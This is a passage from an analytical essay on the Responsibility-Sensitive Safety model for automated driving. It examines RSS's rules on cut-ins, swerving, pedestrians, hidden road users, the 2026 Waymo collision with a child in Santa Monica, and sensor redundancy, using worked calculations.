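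- Definition 13 requires the ego vehicle to carry out a legal evasive manoeuvre if one exists and the other car has broken its own proper response.

In its discussion of crash types, Mobileye expects the car behind to brake moderately after an unsafe cut-in, so that the danger doesn't last long even though somebody else caused it.

This closes much of the gap. In the example, braking at only 1 m/s² would prevent the crash if the ego vehicle began one second after the situation became dangerous. But the other car hasn't broken any rule by then. It has 2 seconds to respond, and its sideways acceleration is within the limit, so the duty to evade begins only at 2.5 seconds. If the ego vehicle then needs a second to react, it has 2.5 m left and must brake at 5 m/s². A sharper cut-in triggers the duty sooner. A driver who crosses a 3 m lane in four seconds must exceed 0.2 m/s², and breaks the rule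 at once if the situation is already dangerous. The delay therefore matters most when a driver drifts across slowly without noticing.

The duty also does not apply if no legal manoeuvre exists. At 2.5 seconds, braking at the 8 m/s² limit would take slightly more than two seconds to restore a safe lengthwise gap. With a planning time of two seconds, braking alone would not count as a legal manoeuvre, even though it would prevent the crash. Definition 13 contains no separate duty to make an unavoidable crash less severe. A planner would presumably brake anyway, but a car that didn't would still comply.

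In ordinary following, RSS requires the ego vehicle to be ready for the car ahead to brake as hard as the standard allows. While evading, the ego vehicle may assume that a driver who has just behaved recklessly will carry on as before, which is a weaker assumption than the rest of RSS uses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept any manoeuvre that, on this assumption, avoids a collision and leads out of danger. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² from 2.5 seconds onwards. If the other car holds its speed, the cars don't touch, and the lengthwise gap is safe again after a little over seven seconds. If the other car brakes at 8 m/s² one second into the manoeuvre, and the ego vehicle takes another second to brake harder, they collide with a speed difference of about 26 km/h. Had the ego vehicle braked at 8 m/s² from the beginning, it would have stopped 15 m behind the other car. Both ways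 of braking comply if the planning time is long enough.

The prediction is even less realistic for sideways motion, because it assumes that a car gaining sideways speed will keep gaining it. In the example, the car would cross the ego vehicle's lane and leave it on the other side within about four and a half seconds, whereas people who change lanes usually straighten up once they are in the new one.

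Checking the basic duties only at the first moment can also let an ego vehicle begin to swerve towards a lane that looks free while its sideways gap to a car in that lane is still safe. If the gap becomes too small moments later, the ego vehicle must stop moving sideways while it is still partly in its original path. It can plan again, but by then it may have no legal manoeuvre left.

Intel's library does not include the duty to evade. *ad rss lib*, the library's description, lists evasive manoeuvres among the missing parts. Intel explains that the library does not predict other cars' movement and has no data on where the road is free, so it cannot check whether a swerve would take the car into an obstacle. The library does not stop the driving software from evading a crash. But in the cut-in above, it would not order lengthwise braking, so avoiding a crash would depend on the software whose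 decisions the library is meant to check.

### When the ego vehicle cuts in

A strict rule would forbid the ego vehicle to change lanes unless everyone else could continue exactly as before. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this as a valid reading of the duty of care but reject it as not useful, because a car that followed it would confuse other drivers and block traffic. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* turns this passage into a sixth rule for RSS, that a car should not wait forever for a perfect gap.

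The argument is a good one, because a car at the end of a slip road in dense traffic may never find a gap that leaves every other driver unaffected, and human drivers routinely slow down to let others in. *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving* says RSS lets a car make progress because it assumes responsible behaviour. It says methods that treat other drivers as adversaries often make the car too cautious. Intel's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)*, a short statement of the company's case, adds that over-cautious automated cars frustrate the people around them. On this view, a precise limit lets a car drive assertively right up to it. Intel cites its test fleet on busy Jerusalem streets as a demonstration, but gives no figures for crashes, near misses or braking by drivers behind.

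What those drivers must do when an automated car drives assertively depends on the values. Suppose an automated car at 20 m/s pulls out in front of a human driver at 30 m/s. With the half-second response time from the first motorway example, the safe distance is 114 m. If the automated car moves over at exactly that distance, the gap becomes too small an instant later because the human is catching up. The lengthwise gap became too small after the sideways gap did, so the human must begin braking at 4 m/s² within half a second.

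The human can usually avoid a collision by doing much less. After a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, braking at about 0.5 m/s² is enough, which may mean little more than lifting off the accelerator. But if the automated car then has to stop, it may brake at up to 8 m/s², and a human who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² will hit it at about 43 km/h. That driver has met the braking requirement and missed only the required response time, which few people could have achieved.

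With Intel's figures for other vehicles, which include a response time of 2 seconds, the automated car would have to leave 213 m, and the same human would stop with 80 m to spare. But those figures undermine much of the case for assertive driving, because in traffic moving at 10 m/s they require a gap of 57 m in front of the human, compared with 16 m for the half-second response time. Drivers in a busy city rarely leave that much room. A regulator who wants automated cars to merge there will be inclined to choose a response time that suits machines, and the human behind will then have to meet it.

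Because the order in which the gaps become too small decides who must respond, a car can also claim space in the next lane without entering it. On an ordinary road, RSS treats all the lanes as one wide lane, so the painted lines don't matter. Suppose the ego vehicle is a safe lengthwise distance ahead of a human driver in the next lane and shifts 30 cm towards the line. It is still inside its own lane, but the sideways gap is now slightly less than the required 73 cm. If the ego vehicle then slows down, the lengthwise gap becomes too small second, so the human must brake for a car that is still in another lane. An earlier version of the RSS paper did not have this loophole, because an unsafe distance mattered only once one car overlapped the strip of road in front of or behind the other.

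Mobileye acknowledges a related problem where roads merge. If a car without priority pushes in while the car with priority still has room to stop, the car with priority can get all the blame for a crash under RSS, although people would often blame the other car too. The company replies that its own car will never be blameless under RSS when people would blame it, because the car will not insist on priority when it has it and will merge assertively but safely when it does not. This reply holds when the Mobileye car has priority, but not when it is the one pushing in, because it is then blameless under RSS even though people would partly blame it.

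### What recorded driving can settle

People share the work of avoiding a crash more flexibly than a rule based on which gap closed last allows. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out to learn from recorded driving how people divide that work. They start from control barrier functions, mathematical conditions that limit a vehicle's controls so that it stays within a safe set of states, and add a share of responsibility for each road user that can change with the scene. This avoids worst-case assumptions. They also use the method to analyse unsafe driving after the event.

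Such a method could have the car behind slow down while the other car is still cutting in, before anyone has broken a rule. But recordings show how drivers share responsibility for avoiding a collision, which may differ from how they should share it. If drivers habitually brake for those who cut in, a system that learns from the recordings may come to rely on that braking.

*Implementation of Road Safety Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) examines motorway lane changes after overtaking and warns that objective safety measures do not always match what drivers perceive as safe. Its method assumes that drivers change lane only when they judge it safe. A recorded lane change is therefore good evidence of what the driver moving over thought was safe, but poor evidence of what the driver behind thought. Both judgements are needed to set a standard for how much a cut-in may require of the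 vehicle behind.

Recordings can also test the values used in safety measures. *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, a project of Arizona's Institute of Automated Mobility, aims to choose these values from existing American recordings of everyday driving. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which presents a motion planner based on an extended RSS, cites several calibration studies of car following, where the main quantities are braking and the distance to the car ahead.

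Sideways values are harder to set realistically. Crossing a 3 m lane in four seconds takes an acceleration of at least 0.375 m/s², almost twice Intel's limit. Using that figure with Intel's other values raises the formula's safe sideways distance for two cars driving straight to about 1.5 m. Cars centred in 3 m lanes would again be too close to pass each other. Intel's lower limit keeps traffic moving, but it depends on the assumption that no car beside the ego vehicle will start a lane change that quickly.

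### Swerving instead of braking

The basic response to danger ahead is to brake, but a driver can sometimes swerve into the next lane instead. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki, 2020) adds swerving to RSS as a valid response. The original RSS model lets a car accelerate forwards and sideways independently. The paper uses a model in which the car moves sideways only by steering while it rolls forward, and checks the swerves against a more detailed vehicle model. It finds that, at higher speeds, cars able to both swerve and brake need less following distance than cars that can only brake. It also proves that no collisions occur if every vehicle keeps the new distance.

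A much cruder calculation than theirs shows why speed matters. Suppose a car needs to move 2 m sideways to clear the one in front, and accelerates sideways at 2 m/s². That takes 1.4 seconds at any speed, whereas the distance needed for braking grows roughly with the square of the speed. With the half-second response time and the other values from the first motorway example, the car needs about 17 m to swerve at 30 m/s, compared with 83 m to brake. At 10 m/s it needs about 15 m to swerve and 16 m to brake, so swerving saves almost no distance.

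Those 17 m are enough only while the next lane stays free. If another car draws alongside, the ego vehicle can no longer swerve and is 66 m short of the distance it needs to brake. To avoid this, it would have to start widening the gap before the other car arrived, so it would need to predict traffic in the next lane as well as watch the car in front. A swerve also puts the following driver at risk. If that driver could see only the ego vehicle, a braking or stationary car suddenly appears ahead, leaving less time to react than if the ego vehicle had slowed down in its lane.

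Intel's cautious limit on sideways acceleration, 0.2 m/s², creates a further conflict because it rules out the quick swerve that rule 5 would otherwise require when another driver cuts in and there is no longer room to brake. The limit suits cars that are passing each other in neighbouring lanes, but a legal evasive manoeuvre must also stay within it. At that acceleration, moving 2 m sideways takes about 4.5 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 134 m.

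## Pedestrians at the kerb and road users hidden from view

A pedestrian can start, stop or turn within a step and does not keep to a lane, so the rules for gaps between cars need some changes to work for people on foot. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues keep the logic of safe distance and proper response, but give each pedestrian a path, a priority and separate values for speed and braking. Hidden road users require further assumptions, because a car cannot keep a safe distance from someone hidden from its sensors.

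### Paths and priority

A pedestrian's path is obvious on a zebra crossing or on the pavement beside a fast road, but not in a residential street. There, RSS uses the same method as for car parks and other places without lanes. This method works out all the paths that each party could take while braking, and counts the distance as safe if none of one party's paths meet the other's. It assumes that a pedestrian may turn at a limited rate during the response time and then continues in a straight line, and that someone standing still could set off in any direction.

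Whether pedestrians or cars have priority depends on the road. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must yield. On other roads with pavements, cars have priority, and their drivers need not worry that somebody will suddenly run out. At a crossing with lights, priority changes with the signal. Rule 3 still applies when a pedestrian doesn't have priority, so a car must brake for one who stepped out at a safe distance.

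The paper gives three examples. In the first, a woman stands in a residential street. The paper assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds before she brakes, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². (For comparison, it puts Usain Bolt's acceleration at 3.09 m/s².) During the delay she moves 25 cm and reaches 1 m/s, and she needs another 25 cm to stop. The car must therefore be able to stay 50 cm away from her, even if it accelerates during its own response time before braking.

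This 50 cm is enough only if the woman starts slowing to a stop half a second after she sets off, although she has priority in this street. If she keeps walking at 1 m/s, she crosses the 50 cm in three quarters of a second, while a car at 30 km/h travels 6 m. The car's part of the distance grows with its speed, but the woman's part stays at 50 cm whether the car passes at 10 km/h or 50 km/h.

Half a second is also a short response time to expect of a person who may not have noticed the car. Intel allows other vehicles 2 seconds. With that response time, the same formula gives a distance of 8 m for a person standing still, and a car that had to stay 8 m from everyone standing in a residential street could hardly drive there.

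In another example, a pedestrian runs along a residential road at 10 km/h. Her possible paths form a triangle, and the paper gives its height as roughly 15 m with the same parameters. Those parameters give only 5.2 m, because she covers 1.6 m during the response time, reaches 3.8 m/s and needs another 3.6 m to stop. A response time of 1.5 seconds would give nearly 15 m, so the paper may have used a different value from the one it states, or it may contain an error.

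The difference affects who is to blame. A car that enters the runner's path closer than this distance has broken the rule, but if it enters farther away and she runs into it, she is responsible. A car that pulls across 8 m in front of a running child is therefore at fault under the printed distance but not under the printed parameters.

### Waiting at a red light

In the remaining example, a pedestrian stands on the pavement at a zebra crossing, facing a red light, while a car approaches on green. The car has priority and may assume that he will stay where he is. It must brake if he steps out while it is still at a safe distance, but it is not responsible if he steps out later and it hits him. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the car can drive past him at normal speed without taking precautions.

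At 50 km/h, with the half-second response time and the other values from the first motorway example, the safe distance from a pedestrian in the road is 37 m. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² after the same delay can stop in 19 m. If a pedestrian steps out when the car is between 19 and 37 m away, the car could stop in time, but the basic rule doesn't hold it responsible if it fails to. The duty to evade covers part of this range, but neither rule affects how fast the car approaches.

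Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of the car. At 50 km/h, the car hits him at 29 km/h. At 40 km/h, it stops with more than 1.5 m to spare. (These figures, like others in this section without a named source, are original calculations.) Both speeds comply with RSS, and both are lawful on most city streets. A human driver might well slow down for a group of children jostling at the kerb, or for someone staring at a phone. Under RSS, whether the car must slow down depends on the colour of the light, whatever the person at the kerb is doing.

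There is a good reason to let cars pass pedestrians at close to normal speed. A person who stands 1 m from a car's path and accelerates towards it at 2 m/s² reaches it in one second. To be sure of stopping within that second, a car with a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s² could go no faster than about 14 km/h. Requiring this beside every occupied pavement would make city traffic very slow. This argues against guaranteeing a stop for every pedestrian, but it does not show that a car should ignore signs that a particular person is about to step out.

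### A search for crashes at a crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* shows how the basic RSS rules judge collisions with pedestrians. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls a simulated car's surroundings and searches for the most likely events that lead to a collision. In this test, a car approached a crosswalk while a pedestrian tried to cross. The program chose the pedestrian's acceleration and added errors to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. It lost points for unlikely choices, and far more if the run ended without a collision.

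The car followed traffic at a safe distance using the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that the researchers also set up to brake for pedestrians. After training the search program, they sampled 1,000 sequences of its choices, recorded those that ended in a collision and used RSS to judge the car's behaviour at each time step. They set the response time to zero because the simulated car had no built-in delay. The acceleration limit was 0.1g (about 1 m/s²) in both directions, and the required braking was 0.7g lengthwise and 0.05g sideways.

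In most of the crashes that the plain search found, the car had behaved properly under the RSS rules. The researchers then changed the scoring so that a crash counted only if the car had broken those rules. Every crash found this way included some improper behaviour, and in most of them the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the time steps.

The search returned some crashes that no car could have avoided, and the researchers wanted to prevent this. In a companion test with two cars and two pedestrians, all 25 failures from the plain search involved a pedestrian coming too close to a car that had stopped well before the crosswalk. When the researchers rewarded variety, without using RSS, the search also returned four failures caused by a car's behaviour towards a pedestrian and six between the two cars.

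However, a crash may still be avoidable even when the car behaved properly under RSS. In one published example, a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car. The car had slowed down, but its behaviour counted as proper because it was not drifting sideways, and would have counted as proper even if it had kept its speed.

The study used only the lengthwise and sideways distance rules, which Mobileye wrote for cars. It left out the duty to evade, which would have required a car to stop for the pedestrian if it still could. It also left out the paths and priorities that RSS gives pedestrians. Under the full model, some of the crashes in which the study judged the car's behaviour proper would probably have counted as breaches. The number is unknown because the study did not check whether harder or earlier braking would have prevented each crash.

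So the experiment is weak evidence of how often the complete RSS would excuse a car that hits a pedestrian. Its proportions also don't carry over to real streets, because the search was designed to find crashes. The experiment is better evidence that, in testing, an engineer who uses the basic rules to discard irrelevant crashes may also discard some that a more careful car would have avoided.

### What a car may ignore behind an obstacle

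Rule 4 requires a car to be careful where visibility is limited. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the most careful reading, which assumes that every hidden place contains a road user moving at the worst possible speed, because the ego vehicle could then never join a main road at a junction where a building blocks the view. Wherever it stopped to look, a car could be approaching from beyond the visible stretch, fast enough to make pulling out dangerous.

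They therefore define which hidden behaviour a car may leave out of account:

- Definition 23 sets the *exposure time*, the first moment at which nothing blocks the line between the ego vehicle and the other road user. From then on the ordinary rules apply.
- Definition 24 covers unreasonable speed. If the situation was already dangerous when the two parties first saw each other, it counts as unreasonable if the average speed of either, since the danger began, was outside set limits. There are limits for lengthwise and for sideways speed, and they can depend on the place, on who has priority and on other conditions.
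- Definition 25 covers situations that could never have arisen if both of the road users in them had followed the rules.
- Definition 26 requires the ego vehicle to be ready for anything else that might be hidden. It must also not cause an unreasonable situation of the first type itself, for instance by shooting out from behind a building.

The speed limit in Definition 24 makes the junction problem solvable. Suppose the ego vehicle may assume that nobody on the main road exceeds 60 km/h. With the values used for the red light, a car at that speed needs 50 m to stop, so the ego vehicle can pull out once it sees 50 m of clear road. A driver at 80 km/h needs 82 m, and if he is 60 m away and out of sight, the ego vehicle may pull out in front of him and still comply. A regulator could set the assumed speed at 80 km/h to allow for speeding, but the ego vehicle would then be stuck at any junction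 with less than 82 m of view.

The limits on sideways speed work the same way. A car passing a parked bus does not have to slow down much, because it may assume that nothing is cutting in from the hidden side. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also apply this to a child behind a parked car, letting the ego vehicle assume that a hidden pedestrian will not step into its path.

The assumption removes the reason to slow down for a child hidden behind a parked car, which is surprising for a rule about being careful. Most driving instructors would use this example to explain rule 4, and it is one of the paper's examples of an occlusion. The arrangement is fair between two drivers, because the hidden one must also creep out slowly and both could learn this, but a small child cannot be expected to know that the car's speed depends on her staying put.

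The definition could accommodate a stricter rule, because its limits may vary with the place and the paper says that the assumed maximum speed should be higher for whoever has priority. Pedestrians have priority in a residential street, so by the paper's reasoning a car there should probably be ready for a hidden pedestrian to move faster than on a main road. But the sentence about the hidden child makes no exception for residential streets.

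### A crash for which nobody involved is responsible

Definition 25 is meant for obstacles hidden by moving traffic. For example, the ego vehicle follows another car on a motorway at a safe distance, and that car hides a third one stopped in the lane ahead. At the last moment the car in front swerves, and the ego vehicle hits the stopped car.

To rule this out, the ego vehicle would have to assume that a stationary car might always be just ahead of the one it is following. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate the gap for a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 10 m/s²:

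$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{30^2}{20} = 45\ \text{m}$$

That is a gap of 1.5 seconds, and they object that motorway drivers commonly keep much less. The calculation leaves out the response time, which would add 15 m if it were half a second.

The solution relies on the car in front also keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. That car can then brake without swerving, and the ego vehicle can stop behind it. The ego vehicle is allowed to assume that the car in front keeps this distance. If that assumption is wrong and a stopped car comes into view, the ego vehicle must respond, and must swerve or brake harder if that would prevent a crash, but there may not be enough room.

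If the ego vehicle then hits the stopped car, it has followed the rules, and the stopped car may have done nothing wrong either. The car that swerved broke the rules by coming too close to the stopped car, but it was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear whether anyone can blame it for a crash between two others. At least one party to any collision must have broken a rule when there are no occlusions, but occlusions make it possible for a crash to happen in which no party to it is responsible.

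Whether the ego vehicle can stop in time depends on the braking value used to calculate its safe distance. Suppose the car in front is 5 m long and swerves away 10 m before a stopped car. The ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, reacts in half a second and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 71 m to stop.

- If the standard relies on it to brake at only 4 m/s², its safe distance is 83 m. It first sees the stopped car from 98 m away and stops with 27 m to spare.
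- If the standard relies on it to brake at 7 m/s², its safe distance is 30 m. It has only 45 m and hits the stopped car at about 74 km/h.

The first distance is far longer than the 45 m that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider too defensive for a motorway. They could call 45 m excessive because they calculated it with emergency braking, while the usual RSS distances assume much gentler braking. Assuming gentle braking gives some protection against hidden obstacles, although nobody chose the value for that purpose. A manufacturer that shortens the gap because its cars brake well loses this protection, and the RSS proof doesn't reflect the loss.

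The paper also proves that no crashes happen, even with occlusions, if everyone follows Definition 26. The proof starts with short distances and extends to longer ones. Two road users 10 cm apart must be able to see each other. If two who are farther apart cannot, a third road user between them is blocking the view. The third is closer to both and responds properly to each, so the two hidden from each other can rely on its behaviour. As printed, the proof assumes that whatever blocks the view is another road user who follows the rules. It does not cover buildings or fences, even though these are the paper's first example of an occlusion. In those cases, safety depends on the speed limits in Definition 24, which pedestrians must also obey.

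### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The crash shows what can happen when a hidden pedestrian does something that RSS allows a car to assume they won't do. It provides little evidence of how well RSS works in practice, though, because none of the published accounts suggests that Waymo's cars follow RSS.

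The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the event in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 in the morning, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the southbound lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed the road quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car was going north at 17 mph (27 km/h) with nobody inside. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight, after she had come from its left and crossed most of its width. She reported minor injuries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), fire department staff evaluated and released her.

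That spot was in a school zone with a limit of 25 mph (40 km/h). The car had left a 15 mph (24 km/h) zone about 12 m earlier.

In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo says its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary report confirms the 17 mph but gives no speed at impact.

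If Waymo's figures are right, the car's quick reaction made a large difference. At 6 mph a car has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph. But the two speeds differ mainly because of when braking starts. If the human and the car both approach at 17 mph and brake at 8 m/s², the human in Waymo's comparison starts braking about a quarter of a second later than the car.

The comparison appears to give the human the same approach speed, and a slightly lower speed would have prevented the collision. At any given braking rate, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph therefore takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225. If the car had been travelling at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, it would have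 stopped before reaching the child, had she appeared at the same distance. Even the slower-reacting human in Waymo's comparison would have stopped in time from about 12 mph.

A human driver may well have been going faster, too. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes Riggs, of the University of San Francisco School of Management, who points out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have done much more harm. A car that started braking at the same point from 25 mph, the legal limit, would have hit the child at about 19 mph. The Waymo car probably did well compared with an ordinary driver. It is harder to say whether it did well compared with a careful driver who had just passed a school at drop-off time, and Waymo's model does not seem to cover that comparison.

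Waymo did not name the model or show the calculation in its statement. Waymo (2022) had announced a peer-reviewed paper on how quickly people respond when a crash is imminent. Slides by Victor (2021) describe a simulated driver who always watches the conflict and achieves the best outcome available from braking alone, braking while steering left, or braking while steering right. This is a demanding standard for responding to an emergency, but it applies only after the driver has chosen a speed. If Waymo used a model of this kind, peer review of the model would not have covered how Waymo applied it to this crash.

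In June, five months after the collision, Waymo announced another benchmark, the Reference Driver, which it describes as a careful, competent human driver (Waymo, 2026). The benchmark is based on *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), a joint study with Delft University of Technology. Four of the paper's seven authors are at Waymo. Nothing indicates that the 14 mph figure came from this benchmark.

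The federal inquiry also covers the earlier decision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January. In its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the nearby school, the time of day and the young pedestrians around. NHTSA planned to examine how the system is meant to behave in and near school zones, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits. It also noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA says the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes vehicles queuing at a stop sign.

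The NTSB was still investigating when it released its preliminary report on 3 March 2026, and had not determined a probable cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November on a later, separate NHTSA inquiry concerning school buses.

The answer would be clearer under RSS than it is in the preliminary report. Until the child came into view, a car could have assumed that nobody would run out between the queuing vehicles and passed them at either 17 or 25 mph. Once the child was visible, the car would have had to respond properly. The school, the hour and the crossing guard would matter only if a regulator had written them into the limits of Definition 24.

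### How slowly a car would have to pass

A regulator might try to close this gap by requiring cars to be ready for a hidden child who runs out at 10 km/h. The speed this allows depends on the distance between the parked or queuing vehicles and the car's path. Suppose the car sees the child when she passes the outer edge of those vehicles, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². To be sure of stopping by the time she reaches its path, the car can go no faster than about 5 km/h if the distance is 1 m, 15 km/h if it is 2 m and 25 km/h if it is 3 m. A human driver who takes a second to react would be limited to about 2 km/h, even with 3 m.

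In a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, this would mean driving at walking pace, and the rule would fail the test of usefulness much as the strictest rule at the junction did. It might still suit the street outside a school for half an hour each morning. Where the road is wide enough, the car could also take the simple precaution of moving away from the parked cars, which RSS doesn't require. By this calculation, each extra metre of clearance allows the car to go about 10 km/h faster with the same guarantee.

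A less strict rule would limit the speed at which the car could hit the child instead of requiring the car to stop first. If the limit were 10 km/h, about the speed Waymo reports for the Santa Monica impact, a car could pass at 15 km/h with 1 m of room and at 25 km/h with 2 m. Drivers already accept some risk of this kind whenever they pass parked cars at 30 km/h. But a regulator who adopted such a rule would have to publish a speed at which a car is allowed to hit a child. The rule also wouldn't fit RSS, which divides hidden behaviour into what a car must be able to handle without a collision and what it may ignore completely.

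## Sensor error: what happens when the car's picture of the road is wrong

Even when nothing blocks the view, a car can only estimate where other road users are and how fast they are moving. The RSS proof treats those estimates as exact. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list four kinds of sensor error: missing an object, reporting a "ghost" that isn't there, measuring a real object inaccurately, and misreading an object's meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light.

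Engineers can keep the driving rules unchanged and try to make serious sensing errors extremely rare. They can also set a limit on the error and have the car prepare for the worst scene the limit allows. Newer designs feed probabilities, or a set of possible scenes, into the rules.

### Making serious mistakes rare

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin with a test of whether the car's picture of the road is good enough, which they call "probably approximately correct". The planning software gives every possible manoeuvre a score, $Q$, for how well it would turn out. The picture is good enough if the manoeuvre chosen from it would score almost as well in the true scene as the best one available:

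$$P\left[\,Q(s,\hat{a}) \ge Q(s,a^{*}) - \varepsilon\,\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $s$ is the true scene, $a^{*}$ is the best manoeuvre for it, and $\hat{a}$ is the manoeuvre the software picks from its estimate of the scene. "Approximately" refers to $\varepsilon$, the loss of quality the designers accept, and "probably" refers to $\delta$, how often they allow a larger loss. They can set several such pairs to require gross errors to be much rarer than mild ones.

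The test measures an error by its effect on the driving. Suppose a car at 30 m/s detects a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. The car must brake at 3 m/s² or more if the vehicle is in its lane, but can carry on if the vehicle is at the roadside. A sideways error of 5 m is only about 3 per cent of the distance, but it can make a vehicle at the roadside appear to be in the lane, or the reverse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways position relative to the lane. For distance along the road, they consider 10 per cent accuracy achievable with reasonably priced sensors.

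This test covers only ride comfort. For safety, the paper counts safety-critical misses, where the car treats a dangerous situation as safe, and safety-critical ghosts, where it treats a safe situation as dangerous. The target is no more than one such mistake in a billion hours of driving. An American driver spends fewer than 300 hours a year on the road, so at that rate one person would drive for more than three million years, on average, before experiencing one.

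Recording a billion hours of driving to check this would take 3.3 million cars a year. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose building three subsystems instead, each with its own technology, and letting them vote. The car treats a situation as safe if at least two of the three classify it as safe, so a single faulty subsystem can cause neither a miss nor a ghost. Suppose each subsystem makes each kind of mistake with a probability of at most $p$ per hour, and that for any two of them

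$$P(\text{both fail}) \le c \cdot P(\text{first fails}) \cdot P(\text{second fails})$$

Three pairs of subsystems could fail together, so the probability of a miss is at most $3cp^2$. The same bound holds for ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most $6cp^2$. If the failures are independent, $c$ is 1, and the system meets the target when each subsystem makes each kind of mistake no more than about once in 77,000 hours. This is the basis for the claim that roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough.

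### Whether the sensors fail together

The saving depends on $c$ being small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that radar works in bad weather but stray metal objects can confuse it, while the reverse is true of cameras. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, both suffer in fog, rain and snow. But the researchers expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there, so the two would seldom make the same mistake at the same time.

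This is plausible for those particular sensors, but it doesn't provide a value for $c$, and fairly ordinary conditions can make $c$ large. Suppose each subsystem fails once in 100,000 hours on average, and all the failures fall in the worst 1 per cent of hours, such as heavy snow at night. Within those hours, each fails once in 1,000. Even if they then fail independently of each other, two given subsystems fail together 100 times as often as the simple multiplication suggests. The bound on serious mistakes becomes 60 times the target, and each subsystem would need nearly 800,000 hours of testing instead of 77,000. (This example, like the others in this section without a named source, is an original calculation.)

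Some faults can also affect different kinds of sensors in the same way. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of sensor faults, warns that software can delay or corrupt data before the car combines it, and that a calibration error can shift positions while every sensor appears to be working. If a shared clock makes all the data a tenth of a second late, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s will place it 3 m too far away, and all three subsystems will agree on the wrong distance.

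Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, worked out how little correlation the argument can tolerate. For two subsystems that each fail with probability $p$, and whose failures have a correlation of $\rho$,

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \rho p + p^2$$

If $p$ is one in 100,000 and the correlation is 0.01, the first term is 1,000 times the second. Then $c$ is about 1,000, and the three-way vote misses its target by a factor of about 600. Redundancy gives its full benefit only if the correlation is about as small as the failure rate.

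In the most favourable scenario considered for Germany, testing a complete perception system directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent subsystems would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to about 37 billion. Proving statistically that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so redundancy does little to reduce the testing needed.

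They also trained pairs of neural networks to classify small images. On handwritten letters, the correlation between the two networks' errors was about 0.71 when they shared training data and 0.58 when they did not. Changing the network's design barely affected the correlation. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit also reduced the correlation, though not by enough.

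Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that these toy images are poor evidence of how strongly a camera's errors correlate with a radar's, but the formula applies to any sensors. A 100,000-hour test cannot show that the failures are almost independent, so it is sufficient only if a regulator accepts an engineering argument that they are.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, by Jack Weast of Intel, applies the same reasoning to two channels, one for cameras and one for radar and lidar. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million hours. Some of the surrounding figures are wrong. Ten million hours at 30 mph is 300 million miles, not the 30 billion the paper gives. One failure in 100 million hours is 2,000 times better than the paper's figure for human drivers, not 10,000 times better as it claims. These errors don't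 affect the multiplication, which is valid only if the channels fail independently.

Weast points out that many sensor errors don't matter, because the driving rules would require the same action either way. For example, a car that misses an object 50 m from the road still drives correctly. Counting only errors that lead to a breach of the rules makes any target easier to reach, provided the rules cover everything that matters.

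### Preparing for the worst reading

Even a well-functioning sensor gives slightly inaccurate readings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect these errors to matter little, because a car designed for a comfortable ride will stay well clear of the limit. But RSS doesn't require the extra room, and in dense traffic there is good reason to drive close to the limit.

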